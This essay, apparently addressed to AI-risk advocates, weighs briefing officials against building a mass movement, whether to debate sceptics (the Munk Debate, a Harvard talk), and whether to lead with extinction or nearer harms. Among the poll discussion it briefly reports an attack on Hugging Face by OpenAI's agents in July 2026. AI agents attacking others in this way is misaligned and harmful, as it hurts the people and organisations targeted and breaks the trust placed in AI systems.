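Other pollsters found strong support for AI regulation when they asked about it directly. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of respondents said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. But when Pew Research Center asked about AI alongside other subjects in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI came eleventh of sixteen.

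| What voters were asked in 2026 | Result for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The single most important issue for Congress | 1% | Navigator Research, May |
| Up to five top priorities for Congress | Outside the top ten | Navigator Research, August |
| Whether AI is very important to their vote | 44% | Pew Research Center, autumn |
| Whether stricter guardrails make a candidate more attractive | Nearly 75% | WSHU, on Quinnipiac's autumn poll |
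| Whether federal action on AI regulation is urgent | 77% | Fox News, May |

Poll results range from 1% to 77% depending on the question. Most voters would like AI regulated, but very few put it ahead of the cost of living. Leicht can argue that advocates don't need to manufacture broad support because it already exists. His opponents can argue that politicians respond to priorities, and that movements turn mild preferences into priorities. None of these polls tests whether a movement would do that.

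### ControlAI's record in Britain

The best test so far of approaching officials is in the British parliament. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence, began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts there. By May 2026, sixteen months later by its assessors' count, 125 had signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. About three staff briefed parliamentarians, so the campaign gained roughly 31 signatories per staff-year (125 ÷ (3 × 1⅓)).

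lgonza and the co-author are hardly neutral. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their data came from ControlAI's own impact report, website and staff, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They declare all of this openly, but they also conclude that ControlAI deserves more money.

Some of the 125 politicians have less power than MPs. Thirty-two sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which leaves about 46 of the 650 MPs. Roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate, but people who agree to meet a stranger about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

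The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of them also collected signatures from politicians at Westminster over a known period with a known number of parliamentary staff, so one can work out the same rate for each:

| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per staff-year | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 31 | Binding rules on the most powerful AI |
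| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | A referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 | A national climate law |

ControlAI was quick, but on these figures it was not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour. The People's Pledge signed up nearly twice as many MPs in less time, although its leaders were rich and well connected and 61% of the public already supported its cause. ControlAI started with an issue that hardly anyone in parliament had thought about.

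The Big Ask has the lowest rate of signatures per head in the table but the biggest result. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing was easy, because an MP only had to add a name to a parliamentary motion, and climate change was already a familiar subject. But signatures per head may be a poor measure of a campaign that aims to get a law passed.

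ControlAI's signatures changed what parliament talked about. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment to a cyber security bill, which ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. When the assessment came out in May, the Commons had not considered the amendment, and the campaign had not led to any law.

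Some of the statement's appeal comes from its wording. It describes superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security, which is a bold thing for a politician to sign, but it asks for binding regulation and doesn't mention a pause or a ban. The government had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signed would just be asking her own party to keep its word. Support among MPs can also shrink at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the 2024 vote.

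ControlAI also campaigns in public. It publishes the names of signatories and has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. These supporters sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza and the co-author credit with 5 to 10 of the signatures. One signature for about every 1,000 to 2,000 emails is a far lower rate than for meetings, but an email takes very little effort and may make the next meeting easier to get.

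A handful of people can get politicians from several parties to take the risk of extinction seriously in public, without a mass movement. It is not yet clear from the British campaign whether ministers will act on it.

### The veto of SB 1047

Each side can cite California as evidence. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, undergo annual outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

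The bill was close to what cautious experts recommend, but most of the big companies fought it anyway. People who want a movement conclude that moderation gained nothing, and they argue that a governor will sign a serious law only when he fears voters more than he fears the industry.

Those who prefer officials can reply that the bill passed both houses without a mass movement behind it, and that only Newsom's veto stopped it. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On this view, working through officials succeeded, though a year later and with a narrower law. SB 53 has no annual outside audits and no shutdown requirement, so how much of a success it was depends on how important one thinks those provisions were.

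The veto of SB 1047 isn't a clean test of either approach. The debate was already fairly public, with Elon Musk and a group of Hollywood actors supporting the bill and Nancy Pelosi opposing it, and nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed if more Californians had written to him. The veto is good evidence that a mild proposal can still attract heavy opposition, but much weaker evidence about what would have overcome that opposition.

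### What the public is owed

The arguments so far are tactical, and better evidence could settle them. The democratic argument, by contrast, is that if companies are taking a serious risk with everyone's lives, people are entitled to know about it and have a say, even if telling them makes no law more likely to pass.

Transformer quotes two people who feel this strongly. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a nonprofit about AI risk, objects that the companies are reshaping society without anyone's consent. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI safety, grew up in India and asks how a small group elsewhere can know what is good for him. Their complaint applies to advocates as well as companies, because someone who believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction and discusses it only with ministers is also making a decision for other people.

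One reply is that the companies create the risk, so they and the government should tell the public about it. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse advocates for staying silent if companies and governments do too. Another reply is that voters elect representatives so that they don't have to study every danger themselves. Briefing an MP is then democratic, at least if the public can find out what the advocate told her. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* questions whether greater openness would lead to much accountability, because most people won't care about a risk that feels remote. That may be true, but it is a doubt about tactics. People still have a claim to be told about a risk they are likely to ignore, just as a patient has a claim to hear a diagnosis.

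Supporters of the democratic argument sometimes overstate what it requires. An advocate can satisfy it by publishing what she tells officials, speaking at open hearings and answering journalists honestly. She does not have to organise marches, and someone who is unsure whether the risk is real can reasonably leave it to others to tell the public about it.

Making the case to the public also does not guarantee the answer an advocate wants. People who have heard the case may still care more about their rent, or accept some danger to get new medicines sooner. An advocate who appeals to their right to decide has to accept that they may decide against her.

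### Waiting for an event

Perhaps advocates matter less than either camp thinks, because people are persuaded mostly by events. The release of GPT-4, for example, seems to have won more support for MIRI's case than advocacy did. If this is the usual pattern, an advocate could work quietly with officials and wait for another such event.

The polls from 2026 can't confirm this. In May, a Fox News poll found that 77% considered action on AI regulation urgent, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can't explain that result because it happened two months later. In the autumn, after the attack, Pew Research Center found that AI still ranked fairly low among voting issues. The two surveys asked different questions, and measuring a change over the summer would require asking the same question before and after. Even if a rise from 7% to 21% were confirmed, it would still be unclear how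 much of it came from the news and how much from campaigns.

PauseAI replies that an organisation has to exist before a shock, which makes unusual policies possible for a short time. A group that starts recruiting that week will be too late, it argues, because it needs trained volunteers, a single clear demand and people who already know their representatives. This is plausible, but so far only a prediction. PauseAI's own record is modest. What it calls the largest AI safety protest to date drew 300 people in London in February 2026. PauseAI was also seeking donations when it made the argument.

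The reply also leaves open how large the organisation must be. Fifty experienced organisers with good contacts might be enough to use a crisis, and they would be easier to keep on message than fifty thousand members who have to be kept active until one comes. Officials need preparation as well. A minister who wants to act right after a disaster will use whatever text is already written, so it makes sense to draft something like the British shutdown amendment years before it can pass.

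A useful warning of an AI disaster may never come. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that pandemics and asteroids vary in size, so people are likely to face a small one first, while a disaster from misaligned AI may be all or nothing. The Hugging Face incident shows that smaller incidents do happen, but not that they will frighten enough people in time. An advocate who is waiting for a shock should therefore set a date to stop waiting. Until then, she can keep briefing officials, publish what she tells them and have a draft law ready, none of which requires a mass movement.

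## Deciding whether to debate a sceptic in front of an audience

An advocate who speaks in public will eventually be invited to debate someone who thinks the risk is imaginary. Organisers like these events because a debate draws a bigger crowd than a lecture. The benefit to the advocate is less clear, because few organisers measure how a debate affects the audience, and the best-known attempt to do so went wrong.

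### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 four AI experts debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, which Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes as sold out. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, so the audience couldn't decide the question by comparing credentials.

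The fullest account of the debate is *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). Von Wendt does public outreach on AI risk and calls himself heavily biased towards the advocates. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, then all four talked for about 40 minutes before closing statements. Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and Bengio thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away. LeCun agreed that superhuman AI was possible, but said nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. He thought the risk was about as low as that of an asteroid wiping people out. Mitchell expected AI to stay below human level for a long time and called talk of extinction ungrounded speculation.

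Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds, which the moderator thought might be a record for the series.

The voting system then broke down, so the organisers had to email the closing ballot to the audience. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered. The end of the video showed 61% for the motion and 39% against, but the organisers later posted a final tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declares a win for LeCun and Mitchell with a swing of 3%.

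Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the swing as 4%, although the published shares for support, 67% and 64%, are three points apart. Rounding probably explains the difference, as a commenter on von Wendt's post suggested. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the shares themselves round to 67% and 64%. The published shares have no decimals, so they can't confirm this.

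### Why the vote says so little

In an invented example, a thousand people vote before a debate, and 670 say yes to the motion. By the end, 300 have gone home or ignored the second ballot, including 225 who had said yes. Nobody changes their mind, but the yes vote falls from 67% to 64% (445 of 700), and the organisers announce a three-point swing to the other side.

For this to happen, a third of the yes voters have to drop out, compared with a little under a quarter of the no voters. This modest difference could arise for reasons unrelated to the arguments, especially when the ballot is emailed.

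Scoring by swing also works against whichever side starts ahead, because that side has more people to lose. If one person in ten on each side switches at random between the two votes, the yes side loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, so 67% becomes 63.6%, which again rounds to 64%. An advocate who starts with 30% of a sceptical audience on her side would rise to 34% through the same random switching, and would probably think she had been persuasive.

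The three-point result was a net swing, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 20% of the audience had moved one way and 17% the other, the swing would still have been three points. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) about a press report of the event therefore misstated the result when it said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions.

None of this proves that Bengio and Tegmark did well. Von Wendt counted raised hands in the seats behind the stage and found almost a tie, and the moderator seemed unable to see a clear majority in the hall. Von Wendt's sample was small and arbitrary, but it suggests a bigger loss than the official one. It is fair to conclude that roughly two-thirds of voters agreed with the advocates both times, and that nobody knows how many people either team persuaded.

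Even when a ballot works, its result may depend on who votes. Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier debate in which the side that distrusted AI won the vote in the hall by 59% to 30%. Online viewers favoured the other side by 60% to 40%, with roughly 140 votes cast.

### How the speakers talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, went through the debate and found five places where the two sides weren't answering each other.

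LeCun's disagreement with Bengio and Tegmark was partly about the meaning of "threat". LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the threat for that to happen. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread through a city, while the fire chief, whose work prevents them from spreading, worries about it every day. The two could agree on every fact about fires and still vote differently on whether fire is a threat.

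The speakers also kept straying from the motion, which named no date and no type of AI. All four argued about how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would lead to it. Byrnes points out that people would still call a meteor an existential threat if it were due to hit the Earth in 2123. He criticises his own side most harshly here, because he thought Bengio came close to conceding that the risk matters only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away.

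The four then drifted into policy. Whether a risk exists and what governments should do about it are separate questions. Byrnes, for example, thought the risk was very large but was weakly against the ban on large training runs that others had just proposed. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that this assumes the motion is false, since a chance of extinction above 10% would deserve attention whatever else is wrong with AI. If the chance is negligible, the argument about distraction is unnecessary.

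Finally, he complained that both teams mixed real arguments with appeals to mood and group loyalty. He thought this was probably good debating but a bad way to find out what is true.

Byrnes sees different cruxes in the disputes with LeCun and Mitchell. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a human-level AI that stays obedient, and Byrnes has technical reasons for thinking that design would fail. The dispute with Mitchell is partly about whether anyone can be 99% sure that the field is more than 30 years from human-level AI, and whether a danger needs a tested mathematical model before it counts as serious. Neither dispute is likely to be settled in 40 minutes, and the advocates needed a different case for each opponent.

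That may have helped the opponents. Von Wendt suspects that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate by comparison. *Munk Debate on AI*, another commentary from the same forum, says it would have been better to have a second opponent who also thought advanced AI could easily be made safe and could explain why.

Listeners on both sides came away without a clear understanding of the case for AI risk. The two reviewers in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, who leaned towards the sceptics, said that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Von Wendt, who was sympathetic to the case, first recorded 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop.

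### A talk with objections at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better at grasping what people value because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

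In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience, before and after the event, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 answered afterwards. The main analysis uses only the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, so it avoids the fault in the invented example above.

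Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The paper's abstract leads with the median, which it gives as 50% before and 70% after. This makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents picked from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

People who knew little about the subject moved most:

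| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about it.) Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections. The newcomers' shifts are harder to interpret, because someone who moves 12 points in an hour may have learnt something important or may not yet know what the other side would say. Their confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's, which is slightly worrying after one evening with one speaker.

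Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study with the moderator. The audience was not sceptical to begin with. They had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a related question about the probability of extinction, and the median answer was 5%. Half of the audience is also missing from the results, including anyone who disliked the talk enough to leave early.

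There was also no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again months later. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the shifts had mostly faded after that long.

People's starting estimates did not significantly predict who would change their minds, so people who started with low estimates were not obviously more stubborn. But this audience probably included few firm sceptics.

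### Arguments without a speaker

The Harvard audience may have responded to the arguments, to Soares, or to the mood in the room. In an earlier survey, from 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments without a speaker or a live audience. They gave Americans short written arguments that AI is dangerous, and asked before and after how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results, which Grace describes as "small and scrappy".

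In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest left theirs unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It did worse than most at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some of these answers must be close to noise, and some debate ballots presumably are too.

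An earlier, much smaller round of the survey was closer to a debate because the page listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. After Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The audience at a debate is certain to hear counterarguments, but the advocate can answer them. The survey page included no answers, though a reader suggested adding them in future.

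The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did worst of all. The average participant had started at 24%, so the same reader guessed that the 5% figure had lowered people's estimates. A debater could easily make the same mistake on stage. The survey is also two years old, and its participants had seen much weaker AI than the public has now.

### Reasons to refuse

Many people refuse debates to avoid giving the other side a platform. According to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, the World Health Organization's European office advises health advocates not to give vocal vaccine deniers centre stage. Denying a platform is a weak reason to refuse to debate someone like LeCun, who already had one without Tegmark's help. The worry also applies to both sides of the AI debate. Mitchell thought that even discussing extinction was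 a dangerous distraction, so by this logic she had a better reason to decline than Tegmark did.

Another worry is false balance. Two speakers on each side make a question look evenly split, which misleads the audience if nearly all experts agree. But Field found in a survey that experts are divided on AI risk, so an even panel represents their opinions reasonably well. If the motion were about imminent extinction, an even panel might make the advocates' view look more common among experts than it is.

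The better reason for refusing is that debates reward showmanship. A quick, confident speaker can beat a careful one who is right. Every admission of uncertainty gives the opponent something to quote in the closing statement, so an honest advocate feels pressure to win by claiming more than she believes, and may lose if she doesn't.

It is less clear that rudeness helps. Von Wendt thought Mitchell's manner might have helped her team while damaging her own reputation, and one of his readers thought it made her look confident. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that hostility barely matters on social media.

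Preparation could easily take a researcher with no stage experience several days, and she might do more good by spending them briefing officials.

### Reasons to accept

A debate can reach people who wouldn't come to a lecture. *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*, an organiser's notes on a student society debate about AI risk at University College London, reports that 60 to 70 people came, about ten times the society's usual attendance. The organiser guessed that fewer than a quarter had read anything on AI safety. The audience was not very sceptical, though, since about two-thirds raised their hands when a speaker asked who thought AI was an existential risk.

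The organiser feared that the event would polarise people, but the speakers agreed that misuse of AI was a serious danger and that regulation and safety testing mattered. One of the sceptics, the technology scholar Jack Stilgoe, seemed surprised that testing could serve people worried about present harms as well as those worried about extinction. The organiser doubts that the debate would have gone this way with an opponent who wanted AI developed as fast as possible.

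Advocates also benefit from hearing a good opponent. Bengio and Tegmark's supporters learnt from the Munk Debate that listeners wanted a concrete account of how a catastrophe would happen, which is useful to know before later interviews. Advocates who ask the public to accept costly laws ought to be willing to answer critics publicly, although they can do so in an article or at a hearing.

Then there is the question of what the audience hears if she stays away.

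### The cost of an empty chair

The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested this in six online experiments with 1,773 people, published in 2019. Five were about vaccination and one was about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants learnt about a made-up disease and heard or read an interview with a man who argued against the vaccine for it. One group got no reply to his arguments. In the other groups, an advocate for science gave facts about the vaccine, named the trick in the man's argument, or did both. For example, if the man demanded a vaccine that is 100% safe, the advocate would name the trick by pointing out that no medical product can meet that standard.

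The denier did most damage when nobody replied. Having an advocate present rather than absent improved attitudes by about half a standard deviation, and people's intention to get vaccinated by slightly more. Replying with facts and pointing out the denier's misleading technique worked about equally well, and doing both brought no clear extra benefit. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among American conservatives, whom the denier swayed more easily.

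A reply reduced the damage but did not reliably undo it. Singal, who covered the experiments for the British Psychological Society, told readers not to expect too much from this kind of debunking.

The denier spoke in every version of the experiment, so the results count against refusing only if the event would go ahead without the advocate. If the organisers would cancel it, her refusal prevents the damage altogether. She can ask them which they would do.

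The findings apply imperfectly to AI risk, mainly because experts agree about vaccine safety but not about AI risk. A vaccine advocate can cite a safety record, but an advocate worried about superintelligence has only a forecast, and her opponent may be a leading researcher with a different one. Calling him a denier would be inaccurate and rude. Accusing him of a rhetorical trick, such as demanding 100% safety, could also easily backfire. If she says that companies should prove their AI is safe before they build it, he can reply that she is the one making that demand.

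The experiments were also easier for the advocate than a real debate would be. Nobody had an opinion about dysomeria beforehand, the denier could not reply, and participants gave their views immediately afterwards.

In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) used mock television discussions to test two remedies for false balance on 887 people. Putting five advocates against one denier, instead of three against three, made no detectable difference, but warning the audience about false balance beforehand reduced the deniers' influence. An AI risk advocate therefore has little reason to ask for a bigger team. She also could not honestly ask for the warning, because it would imply that nearly all experts are on one side, and experts on AI risk disagree. She could ask the moderator to outline that disagreement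 at the start. This would be fair to everyone, though no experiment shows that it would help her.

### Judging an invitation

On this evidence, a debate slightly changes the views of a minority of the audience, and the advocate can't be sure in which direction. A debate is worth accepting when it brings new listeners and the drawbacks are modest. These checks take an hour or so, and a bad answer to any of the first five is enough reason to decline or offer something else.

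1. Ask who will be in the room, who will watch the recording, and what the organisers will do if you say no. If most of the audience already agree with you, a talk followed by hard questions, as at Harvard, will teach them more. If your refusal would cancel a hostile event, that counts in favour of refusing.
2. Rewrite the motion until both sides would agree on what it means. "AI poses an existential threat" left the Munk speakers free to argue about four or five different things. "There is at least a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" is about the risk, and "Governments should license the largest training runs" is about policy. Choose one of the two subjects.
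3. Insist on a format with time to reply. Look for long turns, a moderator who brings speakers back to the motion, and a full recording that you may publish, so that a clipped sentence isn't all that survives.
4. Read what the opponent has written lately, find the crux, and write out their case in words they would accept. If there are two opponents, do this for each. Decline if they mostly trade in insults, or if you can't think of anything they might say that you would concede.
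5. Consider whether you are the right speaker. Rehearse with someone who disagrees with you, and prepare a step-by-step account of how a catastrophe could happen. Say what every number refers to. If a colleague is better at this, pass on the invitation.
6. Agree on the measurement before you accept. Each person should put the same code on both ballots, so that the organisers can match them and report how many moved each way and how many never voted again. Ask how much the issue matters to people as well as whether they believe in the risk, and email them the same questions six months later. Decide now what result would make you turn down the next invitation.

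## Choosing what to say: extinction, nearer harms, or both

An advocate who has found an audience still has to choose a frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. She could lead with extinction, because it is the worst outcome. She could lead with near-term harms, which people already see or expect soon in their own lives, such as a lost job or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Or she could start with near-term harms and explain how they connect to the risk of extinction.

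Researchers have tested this choice of message more carefully than they have tested debates. But some measured worry, while others measured willingness to act or support for a law, and a message that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Leading with extinction

MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI all lead with extinction. Their best argument is that a worldwide halt to frontier AI would be enormously expensive, and deepfakes or job losses wouldn't justify it. Someone who has heard only about those harms would sensibly prefer a law against deepfakes or money for retraining. In its communications plan, MIRI says it expects politicians to pass strong enough laws only once they understand that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

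Many people may not have heard the case that AI could cause human extinction. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), British adults named the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Without prompting, 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. The figure is two years old and has probably risen, but it suggests that most people at the time had never considered the argument, rather than having rejected it.

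Explaining it might therefore help. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the change, because people were judging their own shift in views straight after reading a worrying article.

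A British poll by Opinium in September 2026 followed weeks of public warnings, including one from an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four adults said such warnings had made them use AI less or stop using it. In the same poll, 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until safeguards improve, and 18% wanted development to stop. People are not very good at knowing why they changed a habit, and using chatbots less does not lead to their regulation. Still, these answers suggest that the public does not dismiss talk of extinction.

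### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Melanie Mitchell complained at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction is a distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits.

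According to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about a future catastrophe, whatever they had read.

An advocate can fairly cite these experiments when a critic says she is making the public forget about bias. They are a weaker reply to someone like Merve Hickok, who complained about the effect on policy. A reader can worry about both problems at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an hour it spends on superintelligence is an hour it can't spend on facial recognition. The experiments did not measure what committees or newspapers do.

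The results are also awkward for advocates who want people to worry most about extinction. Headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but their existing worries remained stronger.

### Leading with near-term harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for starting with nearer harms. The two lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation. The group fears extinction from AI, but thinks people will press for AI laws only if they can picture the harm. They recommend talking about jobs, and about children and relationships.

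Part of their evidence is Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out. In August 2025 the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" then rose far higher than searches for "AI extinction" ever had, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. They concede that searching for a topic is very different from campaigning on it.

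In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs ranked highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

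This method forces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages worked. It also relies on people's guesses about what would make them act. And three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One strange line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, and a clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

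Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a better test. Its funding proposal on Manifund described showing people different AI harms and measuring both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition. The finished trial, published in March 2026, was randomised and pre-registered, meaning that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, and had 3,467 British participants. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

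The scores almost certainly measure each harm relative to the strongest one, so the 14 for extinction does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. On an absolute scale, environmental harms would have scored exactly 100 only if every reader had been as willing to act as the scale allowed, which is unlikely. If reading about the environment had raised willingness to act by 10 points and reading about extinction had raised it by 1.4, a relative index would show 100 and 14. It would show the same scores if the increases had been 1 point and 0.14. The index therefore shows that extinction raised willingness to act much less than environmental harm did, but not how much either raised it.

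More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. That is a good sign that they meant some of what they said, though signing online takes seconds. The figure covers all participants, whichever harm they read about, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction led more people to sign than reading about other harms.

Another experiment, run online by Brodeur, supports the result for the environment. Negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidising it. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

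Jobs are a less reliable subject than the American ranking suggests, even though many people worry about them. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* covers a King's College London survey in which 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. But in Seismic's focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of it as a political matter and assumed it was up to them to retrain. This may be why job losses scored only 58 in the British trial.

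AI in general is also becoming more important to voters, though from a low starting point. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that Americans ranked it 29th of 39 issues, but that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. An advocate who leads with near-term harms would be following that trend. She would still have to show that it leads to concern about the risk she cares about most.

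### Why extinction might be a hard sell

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages perform poorly, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that these reasons explain how people respond to AI risk. All three rest on research into other subjects.

The first explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. Terror management theory holds that such reminders make people defend their existing view of the world, so a book title that ends in "everyone dies" might attract readers' attention but lead them to dismiss the argument. However, in Many Labs 4, a large replication project published in 2022, psychologists at 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results, although the theory's defenders dispute how the project tested it. The Zurich experiments are also evidence against a strong version of this explanation,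 because headlines about catastrophe did raise people's fear of catastrophe.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, a bias that is well documented even among educated people who know about it. This bias would make any forecast of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, including a warning that AI will take most office jobs within five years. It therefore can't easily explain why warnings about extinction do worse than warnings about jobs.

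The third reason is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This reason is the most convincing of the three because it predicts what the message tests found. One objection is that nuclear war would be just as final, yet the threat of it still produced a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from their own lives. If that is right, extinction messages should become more persuasive once there is a real incident to point to, as there has been for AI since July 2026.

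### The claim that concern has halved

Campaigners who prefer to talk about near-term harms sometimes add that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite warnings about extinction. They attribute these figures to the Seismic Foundation.

Seismic's survey cannot show such a fall on its own. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. The earlier figure of 67% must come from a different survey, with its own wording and perhaps its own countries. Even on the same day, the questions "Are you concerned about losing control of AI?" and "Which of these AI risks concern you most?" could easily produce answers 30 points apart.

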